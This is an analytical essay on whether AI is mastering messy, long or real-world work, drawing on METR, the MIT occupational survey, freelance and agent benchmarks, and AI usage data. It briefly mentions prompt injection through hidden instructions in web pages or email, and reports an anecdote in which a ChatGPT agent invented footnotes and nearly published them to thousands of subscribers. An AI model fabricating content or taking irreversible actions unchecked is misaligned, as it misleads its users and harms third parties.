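METR's reviews suggest that models can improve at meeting standards that are harder to check. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, although METR did not investigate how Anthropic achieved it. Rubrics should help less when nobody yet knows what will succeed. In business strategy, which is Toner's example, a rubric can require a plan to discuss competitors, but it may take years to find out whether the plan works.

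### Context that nobody has written down

A model can read a whole code base as text, but many workplaces don't record what their staff know. Toner describes a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University and has to use several awkward websites, recognise which guidance is out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception. An AI built to do this at Georgetown might be of little use at another university.

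Kwa and colleagues tested AI models from 2024 on a handful of jobs from METR's own code base. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and an outside contractor 93 minutes, while the models failed in all of about 30 attempts. The models knew the tools better than the contractors did, but had trouble with the wider context of the code base. Because the test covered so few jobs and used 2024 models, it can't show how much missing context holds back current models.

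Better continual learning could help, but the AI would also have to look for information. In METR's other tests, agents often guessed how software worked and read the available instructions only after an error.

### Opponents who look for weaknesses

An ordinary test measures how often an AI succeeds on a fixed set of problems, but an opponent can look for the problems the AI fails on and repeat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person. Human amateurs could beat their program, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

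KataGo is not a language model, and the attackers could practise against it as often as they liked. Language models have a similar weakness when an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email. Toner thinks such attacks already limit the use of AI agents and expects the problem to vary between industries. A research group using AI in its own laboratory has little to fear, but an army's opponents have strong reasons to sabotage its systems.

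Kwa and colleagues noticed that newer models had become much better at tasks that required defeating an opposing strategy. Real attackers can change their strategy when the models improve, so AI might still take a long time to become reliable at such work.

### Irreversible mistakes and changing surroundings

Irreversible actions make work harder for AI because it can't repair the mistakes it notices. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 20% of jobs but notices three quarters of those mistakes. It would fail 5% of the time if it could undo the ones it noticed, and 20% of the time if it could not. Irreversible actions also make practice difficult, because reinforcement learning usually requires many attempts from the same starting point.

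Epoch AI's author encountered this risk when he asked ChatGPT to transfer an article to Substack, a newsletter service. The agent produced false footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent them to more than ten thousand subscribers, though it didn't press it. This is an anecdote, and measuring the risk would require counting damaging actions over many jobs.

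A changing environment adds time pressure. Gaia2, a 2025 benchmark from Meta, simulates everyday apps in which messages arrive and events happen while the AI is working. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 42%, but failed the time-sensitive tasks. Scores on those tasks rose when the researchers ignored the time models spent thinking, so slow responses caused part of the problem. Faster computers could help reduce that delay, but an AI that doesn't notice its plan is out of date would need a different improvement.

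### Dealings with several people

Toner points out that AI can already build a relationship with one person through text, but that this is very different from managing a video call between people with conflicting aims or earning a supplier's trust over several years.

She also describes a trial in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop for its employees. Claude hesitated to accept $100 for drinks that cost $15. After employees began asking for tungsten cubes, it sold metal objects at a loss because it had not checked their cost. The trial shows several weaknesses, but we can't tell from it how much they reflect difficulty with people and how much they reflect poor business sense.

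τ²-bench, a 2025 test from the company Sierra, comes closer to isolating the effect of another person. The AI must solve a technical problem either alone or by guiding a simulated customer who controls some of the equipment. Having to guide the customer lowered success by roughly 20 percentage points for the models the researchers compared. But a language model played the customer, and the test involved no groups or lasting relationships.

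### Contact with the physical world

Physical work is hard for AI because data is scarce, practice wears out equipment, and a robot's mistakes can cause damage. METR estimates that AI has a short time horizon for making coffee and is improving slowly at driving, but these estimates don't show how much each difficulty contributes.

Tasks within a single field also vary in how much they depend on the physical world. Toner notes that robots can already mix certain materials and measure their properties automatically. Her husband's chemistry research involves building parts, finding out why they don't work, and building new ones. She adds that an event planner can do much of the job online, but may still need to walk through the venue.

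### METR's messiness score

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure many of these features together. For each of METR's longer tasks, two contractors and a researcher judged which of 16 features were present. These included an irreversible mistake that a weaker professional might easily make, an opponent that exploits errors, a need for real-time coordination, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. A task's *messiness* score is the number of features present. The tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

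Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. That probably overstates the effect, because the researchers had chosen features that seemed to trouble the models of the time. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and the messiness score gives every feature equal weight.

An experiment by METR shows how hard it is to judge messiness in advance. People and OpenAI's o1 had to find a fact in a collection of documents. METR then made the search messier by scrambling the file names and no longer saying which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, the instructions gave a slightly wrong name, and o1 often searched for that exact name and then guessed.

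In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that no model exceeded 30% success on the messier half of the tasks. He argues that METR should have made this its main result because those tasks are more like real work. His criticism is reasonable when people use the time horizon to estimate what AI can do today. But some of the low success was due to the tasks' length, and a forecast also depends on how fast success is rising.

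On tasks shorter than an hour, AI success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, for both messier and cleaner tasks. At that rate, one extra point of messiness delays a given level of success by about six months. By extrapolation, AI would reach the same level of success on a research paper about three to five and a half years later than on a task of average messiness. This estimate is very rough, because METR had no tasks that messy and success rates can't keep rising at a constant rate.

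How long messy tasks lag behind clean ones depends on whether AI improves at the same rate on both. Suppose AI succeeds on 50% of clean tasks and 30% of messy ones. If both rates rise by 40 points every 28 months, messy tasks reach 80% about 14 months after clean ones. If success on messy tasks rises half as fast, the lag is about four years. METR's result supports equal rates of improvement, but only for mildly messy software tasks and models released by early 2025.

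### Whether the difficult features occur together

Suppose there are 100 tasks and four features that AI cannot yet handle, each present in 20 of the tasks. AI can do a task once it can handle all of these features that the task has, and each advance lets AI handle one more feature in every task. The table shows how many tasks AI could do.

| Advances made | Features always occur together | Features occur independently | Features never occur together |
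|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 41 | 20 |
| One | 80 | 51 | 40 |
| Two | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Three | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Four | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the features always occur together, fewer tasks are out of reach, and AI masters them all at once after the fourth advance. Many more tasks are out of reach when the features occur separately, and AI masters them over a longer period. AI masters the last task on the same date either way. That date would be earlier if one advance dealt with several features, for example if better judgement helped with both unclear goals and difficult people.

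Many jobs combine these features. Toner's grant manager needs unwritten knowledge and good relationships, and event planning is hard to score, requires dealing with suppliers and includes physical work. But the features can occur separately. Go has an opponent, but its rules are complete and anyone can check who won. A newsletter article is hard to grade, but its author can revise it many times before publishing.

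Kwa and colleagues found that messiness increases with task length, so long projects may combine more difficulties. Different models also tend to do better or worse than task length predicts on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38. The models therefore share some difficulties that length doesn't capture, but the correlation doesn't show what they are. METR's analysis adds its 16 messiness ratings together, so it doesn't show which features occur together. METR also mostly chose tasks that a program could score, which makes them a poor sample for this purpose.

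A better study would rate each feature separately in a representative sample of real tasks. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, is a starting point because it rates occupations on the consequences of errors, contact with other people and physical conditions. But those ratings describe whole occupations. A nurse may do physical work in the morning and negotiate with a family in the afternoon, so an occupation can rate high on both features even if no single task has both. Researchers would have to rate each task separately.

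## Occupational work graded by experts

O*NET lists almost 19,000 tasks, and for most of them no program can grade the work, so someone who does the job has to judge it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech asked experienced workers to rate AI answers to more than 6,000 of these tasks and collected over 60,000 ratings. The researchers believe this is the broadest assessment of its kind so far.

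The researchers wanted to know whether AI progress is a "crashing wave" or a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing at a narrow set of tasks to nearly always succeeding, and then does the same with the next set. In a rising tide, success rates climb gradually on a wide range of tasks at once. They concluded that AI progress on written work is mostly a rising tide.

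### How the survey worked

GPT-5 turned each O*NET task into examples of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. Five language models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered each example. A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated all five answers and estimated how long the example would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours.

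Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would view it. A rating of 1 to 3 meant most or all of the answer needed redoing, 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing, and 7 or above meant it needed no edits. A 7 was minimally sufficient, an 8 was as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 was better.

The main results count any rating of 7 or above as a success, and the models met that standard 60% of the time. They reached average quality 49.7% of the time and superior quality 27%. These rates are averages that include small and old models. Among the best models of each period, the success rate on tasks that take people 1.5 hours rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

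Mertens and colleagues had published preliminary results in March 2026, and the July version changed several of them.

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Change in log-odds of success when a task is ten times longer | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Lowest success rate (legal) | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| Highest success rate (installation, maintenance and repair) | 72.5% | 69.0% |
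| Projected success on most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

Both versions tested models released no later than August 2025, so the changes come from extra ratings, not better AI. The March figure for installation and repair was based on only 120 ratings, compared with 920 in July. The three-point rise for legal work is therefore not evidence that AI is catching up in that field.

### Success falls slowly as tasks get longer

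The log-odds of success are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A fall of 0.27 is small. If AI succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length, it would succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long.

Success falls much more steeply on METR's software tasks. The average slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, described earlier, equals about −2.0 per tenfold increase (3.3 doublings), which would lower success from 60% to about 17%. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, which would lower success from 60% to about 34%. The difference may arise because METR fits a separate curve to each model, whereas a single curve fitted to models of very different ability is flatter. Both slopes are at least four times as steep as the survey's.

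The MIT researchers checked several explanations for the survey's flatter slope. METR includes tasks that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones only changed its slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve. But the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27, and the researchers consider that implausible. Fitting each model separately also made little difference. They think the type of work is a more likely cause, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and the survey's tasks often don't.

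Errors in the ratings could explain part of the difference. If workers got one verdict in five wrong at random, a true fall in success from 90% to 40% would appear as a fall from 74% to 44%. Short answers may also hide some of the difficulty of long tasks. The researchers told the models to write no more than 700 words. A worker can judge whether a 600-word plan for a training programme looks sensible, but not whether the programme would succeed.

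### Broad improvement and a slow approach to reliability

For the best models, Mertens and colleagues estimate that the log-odds of success rise by about 0.41 a year at every task length. The table compares what this implies with METR's curve, using a slope of 0.6 per doubling and a time horizon that doubles every 131 days.

| | MIT survey | METR's software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between 5-minute and 24-hour tasks reaching the same success rate | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |
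| Time for a task to go from 60% to 90% success | 4.4 years | 1.1 years |
| Time for a task to go from 90% to 99% success | 5.8 years | 1.4 years |

On the survey's flatter curve, AI's success rates on short and long tasks are never far apart, so it improves at all of them together. But AI takes about ten years to go from 60% to 99% success on each task, compared with two and a half years on METR's curve. A flat curve therefore supports the view that AI's abilities rise together, but gives little support to the idea that AI will master the last tasks within a short period.

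The researchers also calculate that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. They warn that this figure depends on how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. If success rates barely fell, a tiny improvement would produce a huge increase in length, so they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

Their projection of 88–97% success by 2030 assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace. They treat it as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. The corresponding ranges for 2030 are 85–96% for average quality and 78–91% for superior quality. AI could reach near-perfect success at average quality by 2035. The reliability a task needs depends on how often a competent worker gets it right, but the survey included no human answers for comparison.

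A flat curve also doesn't show that every task improves gradually. If AI always succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length and always failed at the other 40%, the curve would be flat. If AI then mastered a few more tasks of every length each year, the average would rise smoothly, but the people who do those tasks would see AI go from useless to reliable in a single step. GPT-5 always solved some of METR's two-hour tasks and never solved others, which suggests that this is a real possibility. The survey is good evidence against waves that move from short tasks to long ones, but weaker evidence against waves that follow some other feature of the work.

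### What the survey leaves out

The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of O*NET's 18,786 tasks, or about 63%. The excluded tasks include work that is mainly physical and any other tasks that GPT-4 rated below that threshold. Many of the last tasks AI will master are probably among them, so the survey is most informative about tasks that AI could already partly do.

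GPT-4 may have applied a fairly broad standard. Its instructions told it to count technology that could be on sale within the next 12 to 24 months, according to *Rising Tides*, a Thinking Aides blog post written with AI help. The post also suggests that the workers, whom the researchers recruited through the survey platform Prolific, probably guessed that they were rating AI. That could have made them harsher or more lenient. The researchers did reject about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates.

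Supplying all the information makes the tasks easier than the same work in an office, where someone first has to find the right file or ask a colleague. The models also couldn't open documents, use software or hold a conversation. Mertens told MIT Sloan's Seb Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that the success rates do not mean the same share of tasks can or should be automated today.

### Differences between occupations

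Mertens and colleagues grouped the tasks into O*NET's 22 job families. The table gives the July results for ten of them.

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length (hours) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | 600 |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 | 3,750 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 | 2,725 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | 5,755 |
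| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 | 5,925 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | 6,510 |
| Education and library | 61.0% | 7.5 | 6,050 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 | 5,680 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 | 5,235 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | 920 |

Repair workers rank first because the survey covers only the part of their job that AI can do in writing, not physical repairs such as mending a boiler. Legal work ranks last, but its 600 ratings cover only about 120 examples, so its true rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

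Task length explains some of the spread. Computer and mathematical tasks take about six times as long on average as office support tasks. Based on the survey's slopes for task length, that difference would account for roughly three to five points of the eight-point gap between them.

The effect of task length also varies between families. In about half of them, success clearly falls as tasks get longer, most steeply in personal care and service (slope −0.39). In the other half, the researchers found no clear relationship. This variation is a reason not to apply one field's time horizon to another.

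Computer and mathematical work ranks near the bottom, which is surprising because programming is usually one of AI's best fields. The test format may be responsible, since the models in the survey had to give a written answer in one go, while a coding agent can normally run its program and correct the errors. If so, an occupation's rank depends on the test as well as on the work.

### Tests that ask for finished work

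In three other tests, the AI must produce the kind of file a client or manager would receive. The tests differ in who supplied the tasks and how good the work has to be.

#### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a similar test. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, and expert graders considered 89% of those well specified. According to *ShellBench* (2026), experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

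When GDPval launched in 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's on just under half of the tasks. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI described AI as close to matching humans on this type of work, which includes writing, web search and administration. But they thought GDPval showed how well AI could assist people, not whether it could complete whole projects.

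#### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects that people had already done for money. They collected most of them from freelancers they hired through the website Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, product designs, architectural drawings and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

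The AI receives the client's brief and the same input files as the freelancer. It succeeds if human evaluators decide that a reasonable client would accept its work and that the work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Evaluators now judge each project as a whole, and they agree with each other more than 94% of the time.

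At launch in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder gave 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

Some of the improvement came from a better setup. The researchers gave the newer models more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. They also set Fable 5's spending limit at $150 per project, three times the usual amount.

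Work that looks good can still fail. For one project, the AI had to draw a floor plan and produce realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked convincing, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model GPT-5.5 had built was crude and had no textures. An automated judge missed many problems of this kind and passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human evaluators did.

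The Center for AI Safety also found that AI's success rate did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. AI took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but it could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. This supports the MIT finding with very different work and without the 700-word limit. The evidence is limited, though, because AI failed at most short projects, so its success rate had little room to fall on long ones.

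#### Agents' Last Exam

A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, built *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) to cover more occupations without needing human graders. The team asked more than 250 experts for projects the experts had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The test has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, all of them computer work, and the team has published about a tenth of them.

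Programs check nearly all of the results, for instance by measuring how far a machined surface would deviate from the design. An AI passes a task only if it earns full credit. It can earn partial credit, but on many tasks one serious fault, such as a cutting tool that would collide with the workpiece, reduces the score to zero.

In the results published in June 2026, the best system, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. No system passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks.

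By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had passed 45.9% of a revised set of 122 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 had each passed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. The tasks changed and the two leaderboards have no models in common, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from better AI.

### Why AI does well on short tasks and badly on whole projects

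The standard of success explains part of the difference. In the MIT survey, AI's success rate falls from 60% to 27% if an answer has to be better than an average worker's. The Remote Labor Index compares AI with experienced freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork.

A project also has more parts that can go wrong. On the revised Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available credit on average but fully completed only 45.9% of the tasks. In Coey's model, a project with ten independent parts and an 83% chance of success on each would succeed about 16% of the time, which is close to Fable 5's result on the Remote Labor Index. If the chance on each part rose to 95%, the project would succeed about 60% of the time, so a small improvement on each part can produce a large increase in completed projects.

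The Remote Labor Index also supplies everything the freelancer needed, so missing information does not explain the difference. But it asks for 3D models, videos and music as well as text. The Center for AI Safety considers operating professional software one of the weakest skills of current agents. If lacking that skill were the main reason agents fail across projects, fixing it would make AI much better at many kinds of project at once.

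Agents' Last Exam can test this idea. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of its public tasks, and agents often try to avoid it by writing scripts. Sun and colleagues also report results for 105 tasks that an agent can attempt without a graphical desktop. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 23.3% of those, almost the same as its 24.0% on the full set. The same system scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands, so it had little trouble with the commands themselves.

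Most failures seem to have a different cause. The researchers sorted Claude Opus 4.7's failed attempts and found that in about three quarters of them the model had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, which they blame on a lack of specialist knowledge. This could count as one shared cause, but knowing how to edit a film is little help in designing a circuit board. If developers have to teach such knowledge field by field, the pattern would look more like a long tail.

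AI could score highly on these tests and still be unable to do the whole job. In a review for Epoch AI, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, excludes projects that require talking to other people and work whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimisation.

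### Whether the lowest-scoring occupations are catching up

The most direct evidence comes from the MIT survey, in which Mertens and colleagues compared older and newer models on the same tasks. Performance improved by a similar amount in most job families, with a few exceptions. This suggests that models are improving about as fast in the occupations where they perform worst as in the others, so the gap is not closing.

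If every job family's log-odds of success rise by 0.41 a year, legal work would reach any given success rate about two years after the written part of installation and repair work, and management, business and computer work would reach it about 1.4 years after. These delays are short compared with the ten years each family would need to go from 60% to 99%. They apply only to written tasks that passed the researchers' screening, so the delays between whole occupations could be much longer.

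It is also unclear which occupations AI is worst at, because the rankings differ between tests. In Sun and colleagues' results, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had similar strengths and weaknesses. Both scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, averaging about 55–85%. They averaged about 50–55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. In the MIT survey, education ranked above computer work, and law came last.

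Snorkel AI tests models separately in several industries, and law is not their weakest field there either. By November 2026, the best model on each test had passed 46.0% of legal tasks, 30.5% of insurance underwriting tasks, 27.8% of manufacturing tasks and 25.1% of financial tasks. The tests may not be equally hard, so these figures don't rank the occupations reliably. The revised Agents' Last Exam doesn't either, because it has only two tasks each in law and education.

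Some occupations may lag because developers have paid less attention to them. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 tests to the 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. They found that developers concentrate on programming, while most employment and economic value lie elsewhere. Sun and colleagues suspect that uneven training also partly explains why scores on their test differ between fields. If they are right, a neglected occupation could catch up quickly once companies start collecting data on it, and its current score is a poor guide to how long catching up would take.

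AI's performance on whole projects seems to be catching up with its performance on shorter tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system went from completing 6 of the 240 projects to 38 in about eight months, a sevenfold increase in its odds of success. In the MIT survey, the best models' odds rose by only about 50% a year. This comparison exaggerates the difference in pace, because the better setup also contributed to the gains on freelance projects and the two studies cover different years. But it is still a reason to doubt that AI will improve at whole projects as slowly as the survey's flat curve suggests.

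## Which occupational tasks people use AI for

Data on AI use cover tasks that users chose themselves, rather than tasks that researchers picked for a test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each analysed large samples of their users' conversations, and Anthropic has also estimated how many of each occupation's tasks people use Claude for. If a few missing abilities prevent AI from doing most of the remaining tasks, use should spread quickly through whole occupations once AI gains those abilities. If the remaining tasks form a long tail that AI masters one by one, use should rise slowly, and most occupations should keep some tasks that people never give to AI.

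### Matching conversations to tasks

Suppose someone pastes a program into Claude and asks why it crashes when a file is empty. Anthropic has arranged O*NET's list of tasks as a tree, and a copy of Claude classifies the conversation by moving from a broad branch, such as software, to a single task, such as modifying software to correct errors. O*NET lists that task under software developers, who belong to its "computer and mathematical" group. The conversation therefore counts as computer work, even if the user is a biologist.

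*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. It was the first paper in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It counted a task as used if the task came up in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. This threshold protects users' privacy, but it is low, at 0.0015% of the sample.

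*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, analysed 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. It used O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks, and classified the user's goal separately from what the AI did. If someone asks how to repair a printer, the user's goal is to repair equipment, but the AI only gives technical advice. People used Copilot most often, and most successfully, to create, gather and pass on information.

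### What people use Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot for

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) analysed conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which people use mostly at work. OpenAI's study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, 2025).

| | Claude.ai | ChatGPT | Copilot Chat |
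|---|---|---|---|
| Period | a week in February 2026 | May 2024 to June 2025 | about a week in February 2026 |
| Sample | 1 million conversations | about 1.1 million conversations | 105,000 conversations and 175,274 separate prompts |
| Share of use for work | 46% | 27% | 82–89% |
| Main uses | computer and mathematical tasks (35%) | practical guidance, seeking information and writing (nearly 80%) | finding information and revising text (almost 60%) |

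Programming made up only about 4% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 35% for Claude. The categories differ slightly, but the gap mostly reflects who uses each service and what for. Forecasters would overestimate programming's share of all AI use if they relied only on Claude's data, and would probably underestimate it if they relied only on ChatGPT's.

People use all three services mainly for work with text, code and information. Handa and colleagues found the least use in transport, healthcare support, and farming, fishing and forestry. In the Copilot data, only 169 of the 332 work activities each made up at least 0.05% of use. People used Copilot more for getting information, and less for documenting or recording it, than you would expect from the number of people who do each kind of work.

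On Claude.ai, the share of conversations in which users delegated a task with little further discussion rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Delegation depends on the product as well as the model. Anthropic (2026) found in its June report that people typically went back and forth 13 times to produce a blog post in its chat products, but gave only one prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code users also left more decisions to the AI than chat users did when both groups used a model from the same class.

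### How much of each occupation's work appears

In the first Anthropic sample, about 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, 11% in at least half and 4% in at least three quarters. Handa and colleagues give an example at each level:

- **Physical therapists (25%).** People used Claude for research and patient education, but not for hands-on treatment.
- **Marketing managers (50%).** People used it for market research and strategy, but not for coordinating trade shows.
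- **Foreign language and literature teachers (75%).** People used it to plan courses, but not to write grant proposals or keep student records.

AI use is far more concentrated in particular occupations than it would be by chance. If every occupation had 20 tasks, roughly the O*NET average, and each task had a 20% chance of appearing in the data, about 37% of occupations would have at least five tasks appear, close to the actual 36%. But only about 0.3% would have at least ten, compared with the actual 11%, and almost none would have 15.

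This could be because tasks in the same occupation need similar abilities, so AI becomes useful for many of them at the same time. That would fit Ethan Mollick's forecast that AI will master tasks in clusters. But it could also be because people who already use Claude for one part of their job try it on the rest, or because some professions adopt new software more readily than others.

### Coverage in later reports

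*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) combines the data from Anthropic's reports and puts the share of occupations with AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks at 49% by November 2025. A task counts if it passed the threshold in any of the samples, so the share can never fall, and it can rise even if people's behaviour stays the same. For example, a task with an even chance of passing the threshold in each sample would have a 94% chance of passing in at least one of four. This effect probably explains some of the rise from 36% to 49%.

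The 49% figure barely changed in the next sample, from February 2026. Users' work had become more varied, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24% to 19% of conversations, but almost all the tasks had appeared before. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 between the two samples and Opus 4.6 at about the time of the new one. Better models therefore did not immediately lead people to use Claude for many new tasks, though three months may be too short for users to change their habits.

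So far, coverage has risen slowly and levelled off, and nearly all occupations had many missing tasks when Anthropic last published the full distribution. This fits a long tail better than gaps closing at the same time. But the evidence is weak, because a sudden change would show most clearly in occupations with high coverage, and the main text of Anthropic's later reports does not update the 11% and 4% figures. A better test would calculate all three shares separately for each sample, with the same number of conversations in each.

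#### Weighting tasks by time and success

A count of tasks can also be misleading because some take up much more of the working day than others. Anthropic's January report therefore estimates "effective AI coverage":

*E* = Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ

Here *w*ⱼ is the share of working time that task *j* takes, and *s*ⱼ is Claude's success rate on it, or zero if the task is missing from the data. Only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers (22%) appear, but one of them, reading documents and entering the data, is most of the job. If those two tasks took 70% of the time and Claude's success rate on both were 80%, effective coverage would be 56%.

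For microbiologists, the weighting lowers coverage, because half of their tasks appear in the data but the laboratory research that takes most of their time does not. An occupation's effective coverage could jump if AI mastered a single task that takes up much of its workers' time, so a jump in one occupation would not by itself show that AI had mastered many remaining tasks together.

Scientists also use Claude more for some tasks than others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 sessions. Researchers spend an estimated 27.6% of their time analysing data, but this work made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code. The scientists surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than analysing data.

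### Comparing use with exposure estimates

Before researchers had much usage data, they estimated which tasks AI could help with. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues made the best-known estimate in their 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs*. They counted a task as *exposed* if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes a person. About 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half exposed.

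These figures measure how many tasks AI could speed up, not how many it could do alone. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that people often take "80% exposed" to mean that 80% of a job will disappear. Drafting contracts is highly exposed if AI lets a lawyer do it twice as fast, but the lawyer still does it.

Anthropic has since combined the two kinds of evidence in a measure it calls observed exposure. The measure starts from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, which give a task 1 if a language model alone could double the worker's speed, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. A feasible task counts only if people use Claude for it at work often enough. It gets full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if a person works on it with Claude. The measure also weights each task by the time workers spend on it.

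In computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic found a theoretical exposure of 94% but an observed exposure of only 33%. Part of the gap exists because observed exposure gives half weight to work people do alongside Claude. If people used Claude for all of that 94% but always worked alongside it, observed exposure would be about 47%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no observed exposure.

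The 2023 ratings predicted fairly well which tasks people would use AI for. About 97% of Claude use was on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated at least partly feasible. But the ratings did not predict how soon people would start using AI for each task, and many feasible tasks remain unused. The ratings also reflect the language models of early 2023, so they could miss tasks that only newer models can do.

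Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. These users use Claude more than most people do, so they are a poor sample of the workforce. On average, they thought AI could do more of their work unaided than observed exposure suggests, but less than theoretical exposure suggests. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers involved judgement and knowledge of the situation.

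### Feasible tasks that people rarely give to AI

Eloundou and colleagues rated the task of authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed. Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed it up, but has not observed Claude doing it. The law may require a qualified person to authorise the prescription, and the AI would need access to the pharmacy's software and the patient's records. The lack of observed use therefore doesn't show that a model couldn't decide which refills to approve.

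Some missing tasks look even easier. Models already help people write many documents similar to a language teacher's grant proposal, so helping with one requires no new ability. The task may be missing because too few teachers write such proposals, or because they use another service. Even if every member of a small profession used Claude for a task they do once a year, that task might not appear 15 times in a one-week sample.

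Companies' data also leave out some of their own customers' use. Handa and colleagues excluded Anthropic's business customers. Counts and colleagues studied only Copilot's chat, not the features that work directly on a document or email, such as a button in Outlook that summarises a discussion. This omission could be one reason documenting and recording information seems rare. Comparing industries, they found that almost half of consulting employees' work activities were missing from Copilot use, but employees may do some of that work in other software.

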